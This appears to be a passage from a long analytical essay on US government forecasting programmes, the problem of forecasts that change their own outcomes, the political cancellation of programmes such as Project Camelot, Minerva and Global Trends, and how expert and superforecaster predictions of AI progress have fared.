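In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which had handed back the prediction market, announced that it would try again. A public platform called INFER opened in February 2022. It grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University, and the University of Maryland ran it with the company Cultivate Labs. Its early questions were about artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. The plan was to pass the results to American decision-makers and to open two more platforms that year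 for government staff, including those at the intelligence agencies.

INFER later moved to RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The evidence on how officials have used it is indirect and not encouraging. In its memo for the administration that took office in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists urged the Director of National Intelligence's office to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that the forecasts had not become a normal part of intelligence reports.

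The Federation proposes that an organisation such as RAND or MITRE run a new programme, with officials from the National Security Council or the Pentagon helping to write the questions. Forecasts would go into regular briefings, and a later review would check whether they had influenced any decisions. The review may be the most valuable part, because nobody collected that information properly for the earlier platforms. But the plan depends on time from the same busy officials who showed little interest before. They might also avoid questions whose answers could reflect badly on their own policies, so somebody independent should help to word the questions. Ciocca and colleagues suggest an editing stage to guard against bias.

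RAND's researchers have since proposed fitting forecasting into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, May 2026). A team that has written three scenarios for who will succeed an ageing president, for example, could attach a few scorable questions to each and track which scenario's forecasts rise. This should alarm fewer people than a rival system would, and it does not need a new office. But it does little to change what analysts gain or lose by giving a numerical forecast. The paper is advice to analysts and their managers, and it is too recent to judge its effect.

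In 2022 Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. Scoring that forecast requires deciding what "adopt" means. Agencies had already been running a platform for ten years, which would count if "adopt" only means running one. It would not count if the word means that analysts regularly cite the forecasts in their reports, because they cited the prediction market only once or twice a year.

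## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Officials rarely acted on the intelligence agencies' prediction market, so its forecasts had little influence on events and were easy to score afterwards. But DARPA hoped that commanders would use warnings from ICEWS to head off crises. A warning that prevents the crisis it predicts will be scored as wrong, even if it was a good one.

### A correct warning with a bad score

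Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten countries an 80% chance of civil war in the coming year. If nobody acts on the forecasts, about eight wars will begin. If a donor responds by sending all ten countries aid that halves the risk, about four will begin.

The forecasts would have had a Brier score of 0.16 if eight wars had begun. Only four began, so they score 0.40, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. An evaluator who ignored the aid would call the forecaster overconfident, because at a true risk of 80% the chance of four wars or fewer is below one in 150. A rival who underestimated the risk without aid and said 40% for each country would look perfectly calibrated and score 0.24. If a donor switched to the rival's forecasts and cancelled the aid, it could expect eight wars the next year.

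The forecaster could have protected their score by guessing that aid would come and forecasting 40% from the start, but the donor might then have spent the money somewhere that looked more dangerous. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast of a disease's spread can prompt drastic public health measures and then look wrong largely because of them.

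Steering events is harder than forecasting them because it requires two estimates instead of one. The donor needs to know the risk with aid and the risk without it, but each country's history shows what happened in only one of those cases. The teams in DARPA's Ground Truth programme could try several policies on the same simulated month, which partly explains why they were better at recommending policies than at predicting outcomes. In a real country, people also notice a policy and respond to it.

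### Merton's prophecies and the Lucas critique

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the problem its best-known name in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. A prediction can also defeat itself. Merton had argued in 1936 that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which slowed or prevented that misery. The forecasts for the ten countries defeated themselves in the same way.

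In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas extended the problem from single predictions to the statistical rules behind them. Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever prices rise as fast as everybody expects. Wage contracts assume inflation of 2%, but in some years it reaches 5%. Labour is then cheap relative to prices, so employers hire more people and unemployment falls to 4%. A statistician correctly reports that three extra points of inflation go with two points less unemployment, so the government makes 5% inflation its policy. Once unions expect this, they write 5% into their contracts. The rule then no longer holds, and unemployment returns to 6% with inflation still at 5%.

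Models of political crises can fail in the same way. Suppose past data show that governments that arrest few opponents rarely face a civil war, and donors begin to reward low arrest counts. Some governments will detain people in secret instead, and the count will no longer help predict civil war. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the narrower point that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on forecasts that alter their own outcomes, warns against treating the whole subject as a restatement of that law. The depositors in Merton's bank, for instance, were not trying to manipulate any measure.

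### Data that depend on the published model

Computer scientists have put these ideas into mathematics. Machine learning normally assumes that the cases a model will be used on come from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the founding paper of this line of research, instead lets the data depend on the published model.

Let θ stand for the model's settings, such as the weights it gives to different risk factors. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears once people have reacted to that model. Each case z combines a country's features with what happened there, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on that case, for example the squared error. A model θₛ is **performatively stable** if

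θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θₛ)

where E means the average. In practice, a forecaster publishes the model, waits for people to react, collects the new data and looks for the model that fits them best. If the search returns the model already in use, that model is stable. A **performatively optimal** model has the smallest average error on the data that it produces itself, so it minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ).

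The example of the ten countries shows why a stable point may not exist. Suppose the donor sends aid only when the published risk is at least 50%. A forecast of 80% brings aid, which lowers the true risk to 40%. The forecaster corrects the figure to 40%, the aid stops, and the risk returns to 80%. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* describes this kind of chase as a cat-and-mouse game.

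Now suppose the donor scales the aid instead, so that each point of published risk lowers the true risk by half a point:

true risk = 80% − ½ × published risk

If the forecaster publishes a risk of 80%, the true risk becomes 40%. Publishing 40% the next year raises it to 60%, publishing 60% then lowers it to 50%, and publishing 50% gives 55%. The figures settle at 53.3%, where the published and true risks agree and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the ten countries can then expect 5.3 wars a year, compared with four in the first year, when the forecast was too high.

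The donor could not learn from its records that more aid would have prevented more wars. It would need data from a year with more aid. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a predictor stable if the data it produces cannot refute its optimality. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes the same distinction between stability, which concerns good predictions in hindsight, and optimality, which concerns what would have happened under another model.

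A stable point can even be the least accurate choice, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves for some cases. Suppose army officers join a coup if they expect it to succeed, so that a published forecast affects the result:

true chance of success = 10% + 0.8 × published chance

| Published chance | True chance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 82% | 75.6% | 0.19 |
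| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

A forecaster who starts at 100% and corrects the figure after each run of coups will move down this table to 50%. That forecast is stable, but it has the worst score of any from 0% to 100%.

The best-scoring forecasts are no better as a guide to policy. Publishing 0% also scores 0.10, because the coup then succeeds only one time in ten. The Brier score therefore gives the same result for a forecast that helps a coup succeed as for one that helps it fail. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to push the world towards a particular outcome. An agency that pays forecasters only for accuracy gives them a reason to make events predictable, whether or not the events are good.

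### "Unrest if aid is cut"

A conditional forecast of unrest if aid is cut has the same weakness as the rule about the bus queue. It describes the cases in which donors usually cut aid, which may be unusual. Suppose donors tend to cut aid to corrupt governments, corruption causes unrest, and cutting aid has no effect on unrest. Unrest would still be more common in countries where aid was cut.

| | Corrupt governments | Sound governments | All |
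|---|---|---|---|
| Aid cut | 24 of 40 have unrest | 1 of 10 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Aid kept | 6 of 10 have unrest | 4 of 40 | 10 of 50 (20%) |

A forecaster can correctly give a 50% chance of unrest if aid is cut and 20% if it continues, but a minister would be wrong to read the gap as the effect of cutting aid. The gap arises because donors mostly cut aid to corrupt countries. Unrest occurs in 60% of the corrupt countries and 10% of the sound ones whatever the donors do, so 35 countries would have unrest whether all aid was cut or all of it continued.

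The same mistake can hide a benefit. In the example of the ten countries, those that received aid had a 40% risk of war. If countries that needed no aid had a 2% risk, a careless reader would conclude that aid makes war twenty times as likely.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the standard notation for the difference. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y when somebody intervenes to make X happen. In the table, P(unrest | aid cut) is 50%, but P(unrest | do(cut aid)) is 35%.

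A statistician can sometimes get from one to the other by comparing corrupt governments that lost their aid with similarly corrupt governments that kept it. That requires a good measure of corruption and some corrupt governments that kept their aid. If all of them had lost it, a statistical program would still produce an estimate, but the estimate would come from the program's assumptions. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, warn that this happens whenever a what-if question concerns conditions too different from those in the data, and that standard methods do not reveal it.

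### FOCUS: rerunning history in a game

Governments rely on untested what-if claims whenever they draw lessons from the past. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American conservatives credited Ronald Reagan with ending the Cold War, while liberals said the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which nobody can observe.

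Intelligence agencies do the same after a failure. A review may decide that the analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions, and the lesson becomes standard practice. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that there was little research on how accurate such judgements are, so there was little evidence that the usual lessons are the right ones. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*, the agency planned to start the programme in July 2018 to test ways of improving these judgements.

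IARPA's *Intelligence Value* explains that hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations because nobody can rerun real history. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that included some of the superforecasters. The team's tournament, advertised by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used the strategy game Civilization 5. In such a game, an evaluator can go back to an earlier turn, change one decision and play on. If a city falls in 30 of 100 replays after its ruler breaks an alliance, the right answer to "What if the ruler had broken the alliance?" is 30%.

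Another team had $4.5 million in funding, according to Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum*. McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, describe its method, which takes analysts through five stages:

1. collecting and judging the information
2. listing several paths that events might have taken
3. drawing the problem as a diagram
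4. reasoning through the different paths
5. making the forecast

The team adapted the method to five sets of challenges. Its main idea was that people who consider more and better hypotheses will make better forecasts.

An IARPA-supported experiment casts doubt on that idea. The participants worked on the West African Ebola outbreak and the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Some took the viewpoints of a health worker, an economist and a legislator, some received the information in instalments, and some did both. These three groups thought of more hypotheses, and more varied ones, than a control group, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

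Other evidence from the programme is more favourable but includes no accuracy figures. IARPA says in its summary that FOCUS helped analysts to answer what-if questions correctly. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) says research in simulated worlds has reinforced the finding that top forecasters can be well calibrated. The programme proved that what-if forecasts can be scored, but the public evidence does not show which method, if any, an agency should teach.

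Scoblic and his co-authors could only measure beliefs about real history. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, sorted opinion into four schools, and estimated how each school's forecasts would change if the past had been different. The most hawkish school gave China a 39% chance of lashing out militarily within ten years, which would have fallen to 32% if Taiwan had spent more on its defence. Most changes were similarly small, which suggests that people sometimes argue fiercely over decisions that, by their own views, made little difference. But the probabilities were the researchers' estimates of what experts think, and an entire school could be wrong about China. Scoblic and his co-authors accept that their method falls short of a gold standard.

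Lee and colleagues have since automated the replays, using language models as the forecasters and the free strategy game Freeciv as the world. They copied a saved game, switched one civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and continued both versions. Nine models all showed a small average gain on questions about the altered worlds, but Lee and colleagues call this part a demonstration, not a full test. The models were also poor at ordinary forecasts far ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.264 at 210 turns.

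Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters for policy because, unlike Lucas's workers, these players never learn to expect a policy. A forecaster could become excellent at answering what-if questions about Freeciv without ever having to account for the Lucas critique.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to record the forecast before the decision, with a figure for each option. The forecaster of the ten wars would write down an 80% chance of war without aid and a 40% chance with it. When the donor sends aid and four wars begin, the evaluator scores the 40% forecast and finds it well calibrated. Nobody can score the 80% forecast, so a forecaster who wants to please the donor can exaggerate it without being caught. Some officials will also dislike a dated record showing that they heard of an 80% risk and did nothing.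 Sealing the forecasts until the year is over stops them from affecting the outcome, but it also stops anyone from using them as warnings.

To check both figures, the donor has to choose at random which countries get aid, so that the aided and unaided groups differ in corruption and other respects only by chance. Suppose five of the ten get aid. On average, two wars begin in the aided group and four in the other, so the trial leaves two wars to happen that aid would have prevented. The result may still be unclear, since about one time in seven the aided group will have at least as many wars as the other. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about 23 countries in each group.

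Real warning lists make this much harder. Only 7% of the Political Instability Task Force's warnings came true. If aid halved that risk, a trial would need about 640 country-years in each group to detect the effect. With about 25 countries on the list each year, the trial would take half a century.

A staggered trial is easier to defend. The donor sends aid to every country but draws lots to decide which five receive it in January and which five in July, then compares the groups over the first six months. The trial can only detect effects that appear within those six months. Rebels in the waiting countries may also attack early, before the aid strengthens the government, which would make the aid look more effective than it is. A government could instead fix a threshold for action in advance, as some AI policy proposals do, and compare countries just above it with those just below. It would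 learn little about countries far from the threshold.

Where trials are impossible, an evaluator can score predictions of the steps leading to a crisis. Suppose the forecaster expects war to begin in the ten countries when unpaid soldiers mutiny, and expects aid to prevent this by paying them. Before the money arrives, the evaluator can check whether soldiers have gone unpaid and small mutinies have started. If both happened in most of the ten countries, the 80% warning looks sound even though only four wars followed. After the money arrives, the evaluator can check whether the soldiers received it and went back to barracks.

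In a 2015 class on the website Edge, Tetlock said that future tournaments should look for small questions of this kind that could tip an important policy debate. As with the ambassador's questions about losing the north, the account linking the steps may be wrong. Soldiers may be paid and still mutiny over a stolen election. A government that knows the donor is watching the payroll may also pay the soldiers on it and neglect everyone else.

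Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Forecasts and decisions* that when the future is too uncertain to forecast well, success should be measured by whether decisions improve. That suits a donor, who cares about wars rather than Brier scores. But an evaluator can only judge a decision better by comparing its results with what another decision would have led to, so the donor would still need the trial or the simulated world.

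## How politics ended several programmes

The intelligence agencies' prediction market closed because no office wanted to run it. Other programmes had willing sponsors but closed after a foreign parliament, American senators or a new administration objected to them. Few of the objectors asked whether the research could predict anything.

### What Camelot's planners intended

Rohde, who worked from archives, describes how Project Camelot's planners at the Special Operations Research Office meant to build their model of internal war. In the first year, the staff would list the features of a society that bear on violent conflict. The planners relied on the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who separated a revolution's preconditions, such as deep social divisions, from its precipitants, such as the formation of a rebel group. The staff would then test the list on 21 internal wars since 1940,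 from Argentina's 1943 revolution to Turkey's 1960 coup. Next, they would do field studies of five countries that seemed close to revolution. The first candidates were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Finally, they would test the model's predictions by studying one more country.

The plan would probably have produced poor forecasts. A list of internal wars leaves out peaceful countries, so the staff could not have told whether the features they found were just as common there. The State Failure Task Force dealt with this thirty years later by comparing each crisis with three stable countries. A final test on one country would also have had only one outcome, which could hardly show whether the model's probabilities were right.

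*Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (Hunt, 2007) puts the project's budget at $1 million to $1.5 million a year, which made it the largest social science contract in American history at the time. Rex Hopper, a sociologist who studied Latin American revolutions, gave up his university post to direct the project. He feared a revolution at home, because he expected computers to put most Americans out of work and leave a small elite in power. Several of his colleagues hoped the project would teach the Army to rely less on force. The head of the office said he took the name Camelot from the legend of King Arthur because it suggested a stable society with peace and justice for all.

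### Chile, and a quarrel in Washington

In the spring of 1965, a few months before work on Camelot was due to start, the anthropologist Hugo Nutini sounded out Chilean scholars about it while he was in the country on other business. He told them, falsely, that the National Science Foundation was paying for it and that famous sociologists, including Robert Merton, were taking part. His motive is still unknown, though he may have guessed how Chileans would react if they knew the Army was paying.

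The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung was then a visiting professor in Chile. He had recently declined an invitation to join Camelot and still had a copy of its task statement, which named the Army as the sponsor. When he told Chilean scholars what it contained, most were outraged. Newspapers on the left and the right called Camelot a Pentagon plot, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation into a breach of Chile's sovereignty. Galtung objected to a study of counterinsurgency that assumed the American army was a force for progress, though he wrote that he saw nothing wrong in general with research sponsored by the Defense Department.

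In mid-June the American ambassador, who had known nothing of Nutini's visit, sent Washington an angry cable. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for research in Chile and that a State Department official sat on Camelot's planning group. Both statements were true, but the State Department had its own reasons to dislike the project. In May it had asked the Army to drop a proposed study of French-Canadian separatists because it would offend Canadians. The department also resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy. The Pentagon had over $20 million for social research in 1965, while the State Department's intelligence bureau had $125,000.

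Until then the State Department had no power to vet the Pentagon's research abroad. One of its intelligence officials wrote that the uproar gave it a chance to act against a "danger we suspected but were unable to prove". Somebody, almost certainly in the State Department, leaked the story to the press, and Senator Eugene McCarthy demanded an inquiry. On 8 July, hours before a congressional hearing, the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, cancelled Camelot. Rohde concludes that a turf war between the two departments ended the project. The archives support this account of its last few weeks, but the State Department could not have won without the anger in Chile.

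### The work goes on

The scandal over the hidden sponsor led to more concealment. The day after the cancellation, the Army gave the office a new task, to research the conditions that favour communist insurgency, and told the staff to divide the work into small studies that would look unconnected. Officials advised against memorable project names. The Pentagon also ordered researchers to classify documents that implied American involvement in other countries' internal conflicts, and forbade them to publish any link between a small study and the larger aim.

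President Lyndon Johnson set up a council in the State Department to review government research abroad. It considered whether a study might embarrass the government, rather than its quality. The council turned down only six of the first 284 studies it considered, but in its first year it attached conditions to 40% of them, often a higher level of secrecy.

Most American social scientists who commented were angrier about this review than about Camelot. No American professional association condemned Camelot, which dismayed colleagues in Latin America. Dale Johnson, one American who did attack it, had been studying Chilean industrialists when Chile's Chamber of Deputies denounced his research as espionage. The larger cuts came a few years later, amid opposition to the Vietnam War. According to the National Academies, Congress cut the security agencies' funding for social and behavioural research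 from $40 million in 1967 to $13.7 million in 1969.

### The Policy Analysis Market

DARPA planned the Policy Analysis Market to forecast events in eight Middle Eastern countries. People would trade contracts on quarterly measures such as a country's political stability, economic growth and military activity, and on American involvement there. For example, a price of 15 cents for a contract paying $1 if unrest in Jordan rose the next quarter would imply about a 15% chance of that rise.

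The design also let traders bet on combinations of events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if American aid to Jordan falls costs 20 cents, and one that pays $1 only if aid falls and unrest rises costs 6 cents. Traders then see a 30% chance (6/20) that unrest will rise if aid falls. As with any conditional forecast, an official could not treat the difference between 15% and 30% as the effect of cutting aid, but might well want to know why traders connected the two.

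On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the market at a press conference, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. *From Analysis to Probability* (Travin, 2026) quotes some of the insults from Congress, including "unbelievably stupid". Critics complained mainly that people could make money by predicting terrorism, and the market's own website had given the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of what people might trade on. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, had been a central figure in the Iran–Contra scandal of the 1980s. Congress was already attacking his office over a plan to search personal records for signs of terrorism, so few members defended the market. Poindexter resigned within weeks.

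Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to design the market, and several other economists defended the idea. They argued that stakes of up to about $100 would have made it a poor way to profit from an attack, since investors could already make far more from a disaster by betting against airline shares. They also argued that a terrorist who did trade on a secret plan would move the price and so help to warn the authorities. But a terrorist with so little to gain has no reason to trade, which weakens the second argument. Joseph Stiglitz, another economist, doubted that ordinary traders knew anything about planned attacks that the agencies did not. The supporters had a stronger case on questions such as Jordan's economy, where knowledge is spread among many people, and they could point to election markets that had done at least as well as opinion polls.

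Travin calls the market a success, but it never opened for trading, so it has no record to judge. Private companies now run markets on similar events for much larger stakes. According to Travin, traders on one of them, Polymarket, put the chance of a peace deal between Armenia and Azerbaijan at roughly 70% before the United States brokered one in August 2025.

### Social scientists on patrol

From 2007 to 2014, the Army's Human Terrain System sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan in small teams, which advised commanders about the local population but did not make forecasts. The programme cost more than $700 million, and three of its social scientists died from attacks in the field.

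The American Anthropological Association's board condemned the programme in 2007. It argued that people cannot freely agree to an interview with a team that arrives with soldiers, that the army might use the answers to choose targets, and that other anthropologists would come under suspicion. Supporters replied that commanders who understood a district would use less force there. According to the National Academies, some of the social scientists involved said their work had made Americans, Iraqis and Afghans safer, while others said it had only helped military operations.

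Congress ordered an evaluation, and the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy, completed it in 2010. Many commanders told the evaluators that the teams were useful, but the evaluators found serious problems with recruitment, training and management. Commanders' opinions cannot show whether the teams' advice reduced deaths, which would take a comparison with similar districts that had no team. The programme lapsed as American troops left Afghanistan.

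### The end of Minerva

The Pentagon first tried to close the Minerva Research Initiative, its programme of university grants for social science, in February 2020, but the programme survived. The plan was part of Defense Secretary Mark Esper's search for savings, which cut more than $5 billion, according to COSSA's *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program*. Minerva cost about $15 million a year. The official reason, quoted by the public broadcaster WGBH, was to match the department's "modernization priorities". David Price, an anthropologist, told WGBH that Minerva had never delivered on its promise to help win over people under occupation, who knew they were occupied.

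In early March 2025 new applicants learned by e-mail that the Pentagon no longer offered the grants, according to Social Science Space. A few days later the department announced that it was ending its whole social science portfolio. It would cancel 91 studies and save $30 million in a year, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported. The press release, reprinted in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), gave fiscal responsibility and a focus on military technology as the reasons. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the portfolio's climate research, writing that the department "does not do climate change crap" in a post quoted by Scientific American.

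Some of the cancelled studies dealt with questions much like those the crisis forecasters worked on. A list published by Free Government Information includes research on how climate, food and urban growth precede instability in Africa, and on what drives migration from Central America and West Africa.

In *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans objects to the closure, which ended three of his projects, including one on how predictions about AI influence defence policy. He argues that $30 million is trivial beside the Pentagon's cost overruns, that the closure may breach Congress's authorisation, and that the government created Minerva because it had failed to understand the countries where it was fighting. He also cites a National Academies review that found the research to be of high quality. Evans had an obvious interest in the programme, but the review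 is independent evidence. It also recommended a much better strategy for getting the findings to people who could use them, which was a problem for the intelligence agencies' prediction market too.

Some researchers went to court. *Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (Chemerinsky, Polsky, Cabraser and colleagues, 2025) asked a federal judge in August 2025 to restore University of California researchers' Defense Department grants. In September the judge, Rita Lin (2025), set aside the terminations while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *UC Researchers Win Release of Federal Funds From More Agencies* (2025) reports that she thought the researchers would probably succeed in showing that the government had cut grants to suppress speech in favour of diversity, equity and inclusion.

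The government's follow-on appeal has been on hold since December 2025. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) upheld part of Lin's earlier order, which covered three other agencies, and reversed part of it. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that every new administration changes what it funds, and that declining to pay for a point of view does not suppress it. Even a final victory for the researchers would restore only existing grants at one university system and would not bring back the Minerva competition.

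### The end of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council had published *Global Trends* every four or five years since 1997, each edition a report on how the world might change over the next 15 to 20 years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report, and rejected a finished draft of the next edition.

Her office, ODNI, explained the closure in its *Fact Sheet*, which called the group one of two "hubs for injecting partisan priorities into intelligence products" and said that the draft broke professional standards of analysis in order to promote a political agenda opposed to the president's national security priorities. The closure was also part of a plan to cut the office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. The office published estimated savings for four other closures or reductions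 but none for this group, so cost was probably not the main reason.

Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* mentions disagreement over whether climate change belongs in intelligence assessments. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, accused Gabbard of censorship in a column on QOSHE, *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that earlier editions of Global Trends had identified the possibility of global pandemics and of more international migration.

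Neither side offered good evidence. The office gave no example of a broken standard, and a forecast can contradict a president's priorities and still be right. Pillar's examples are also weak, because a report that lists many possibilities over twenty years will nearly always include some that come true. Scoring the reports would require probabilities and deadlines, and the rejected draft could not have been fully tested until the 2040s. Outside reviewers could still have checked the draft's sources and reasoning if the office had published it.

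Gabbard also told IARPA to fund solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never be useful. That could rule out programmes like ACE, which needed several years of questions to establish which forecasting methods worked.

### Which objections concerned accuracy

The critics had several different complaints, and an accurate forecast would have answered few of them.

| Objection | Where critics raised it | What might have met it |
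|---|---|---|
| The purpose is wrong | Camelot, the Policy Analysis Market, the Human Terrain System, climate studies in Minerva | A different use for the research |
| The sponsor is hidden | Camelot | Naming the Army from the start |
| The people studied have no say | Camelot, the Human Terrain System | Consent from those interviewed, and agreement with the country's own scholars and government |
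| The work is partisan | Global Trends | Publishing the evidence for outside review |
| It costs too much | The Policy Analysis Market, Minerva, Global Trends | Evidence that it improved decisions |

Better predictions could even have strengthened the objection to purpose. A Chilean who feared that the United States would use Camelot to keep its allies in power would have had more to fear from a model that worked. Accuracy matters more to the argument about cost, because money spent on unreliable forecasts is wasted. But the Pentagon ended Minerva despite its good review, and did not dispute the quality of the research in its announcement.

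Some officials doubted that Camelot would work. Months before the scandal, according to the National Academies, they were worried by "vague and formless" descriptions of its methods. DARPA's experts on counterinsurgency and members of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought it would probably have failed on its merits. These doubts did not stop the project, and the opposition from Chile's deputies did not depend on them.

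In 1967 DARPA hired a company called Simulmatics to find out why Vietnamese villagers supported one side or the other. Government experts said the researchers seemed to have taken a book of scientific rules and broken each one. DARPA could make that judgement because it saw the studies. Outsiders were much less able to judge the work that replaced Camelot, because the Army had classified much of it and hidden how the parts fitted together. By contrast, King and Zeng could correct the State Failure Task Force's inflated probabilities because they could examine its reports and data.

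## How forecasts about AI and its effects have fared

Three years before the Pentagon closed Minerva, the Forecasting Research Institute, a private organisation whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, tried the methods of IARPA's ACE programme on threats to humanity. It asks superforecasters and specialists about these threats, and many of its questions concern AI. Enough of those questions have now been resolved to judge the forecasts. Forecasters with excellent records on elections and wars badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasts about jobs are harder to judge, but the boldest have so far predicted much more change than has occurred.

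### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts, many of them specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025.

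Four of the 38 questions were about tests of AI. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

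| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as plain yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' figures would have a Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists' 0.58, both far worse than answering 50% every time. But the four mistakes were hardly separate, because language models improved much faster than people expected, which raised the first three test scores and probably helped with the Olympiad too. An evaluator would learn more about a forecaster from forecasts of coups in four different countries than from forecasts of four tests of the same technology.

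The specialists' lead is weak evidence that they understood AI better. They also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where their optimism was wrong. Superforecasters predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

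Neither group beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. The social scientists in the Forecasting Collaborative also struggled to beat their baselines.

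The institute wanted to use these scores to decide whose warnings about the distant future deserve more trust, but could not because accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

In an earlier contest, in 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they also guessed too low. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they guessed too low again in a follow-up for 2023. Machine learning experts guessed even lower, whereas in the tournament they had guessed higher than the forecasters.

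Part of the error may have come from underestimating growth in spending on AI training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that spending on the largest training runs was growing by 34% to 91% a year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares this with the tournament's forecasts, in which superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, growth of 34% by 10, and growth of 91% by about 180. Anyone who expected growth of only 11% a year had good reason to expect slow progress in AI as well.

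### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including professors of computer science and economics, staff of the leading AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. The survey is meant to record the full range of beliefs about AI and the reasons for them, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of the questions extend to 2030 or 2040, but events have already made several out of date.

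| Question | What the experts said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Will models saturate FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030? | 23% of experts said yes | 98% on its hardest tier by September 2026 |
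| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | 60% chance | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

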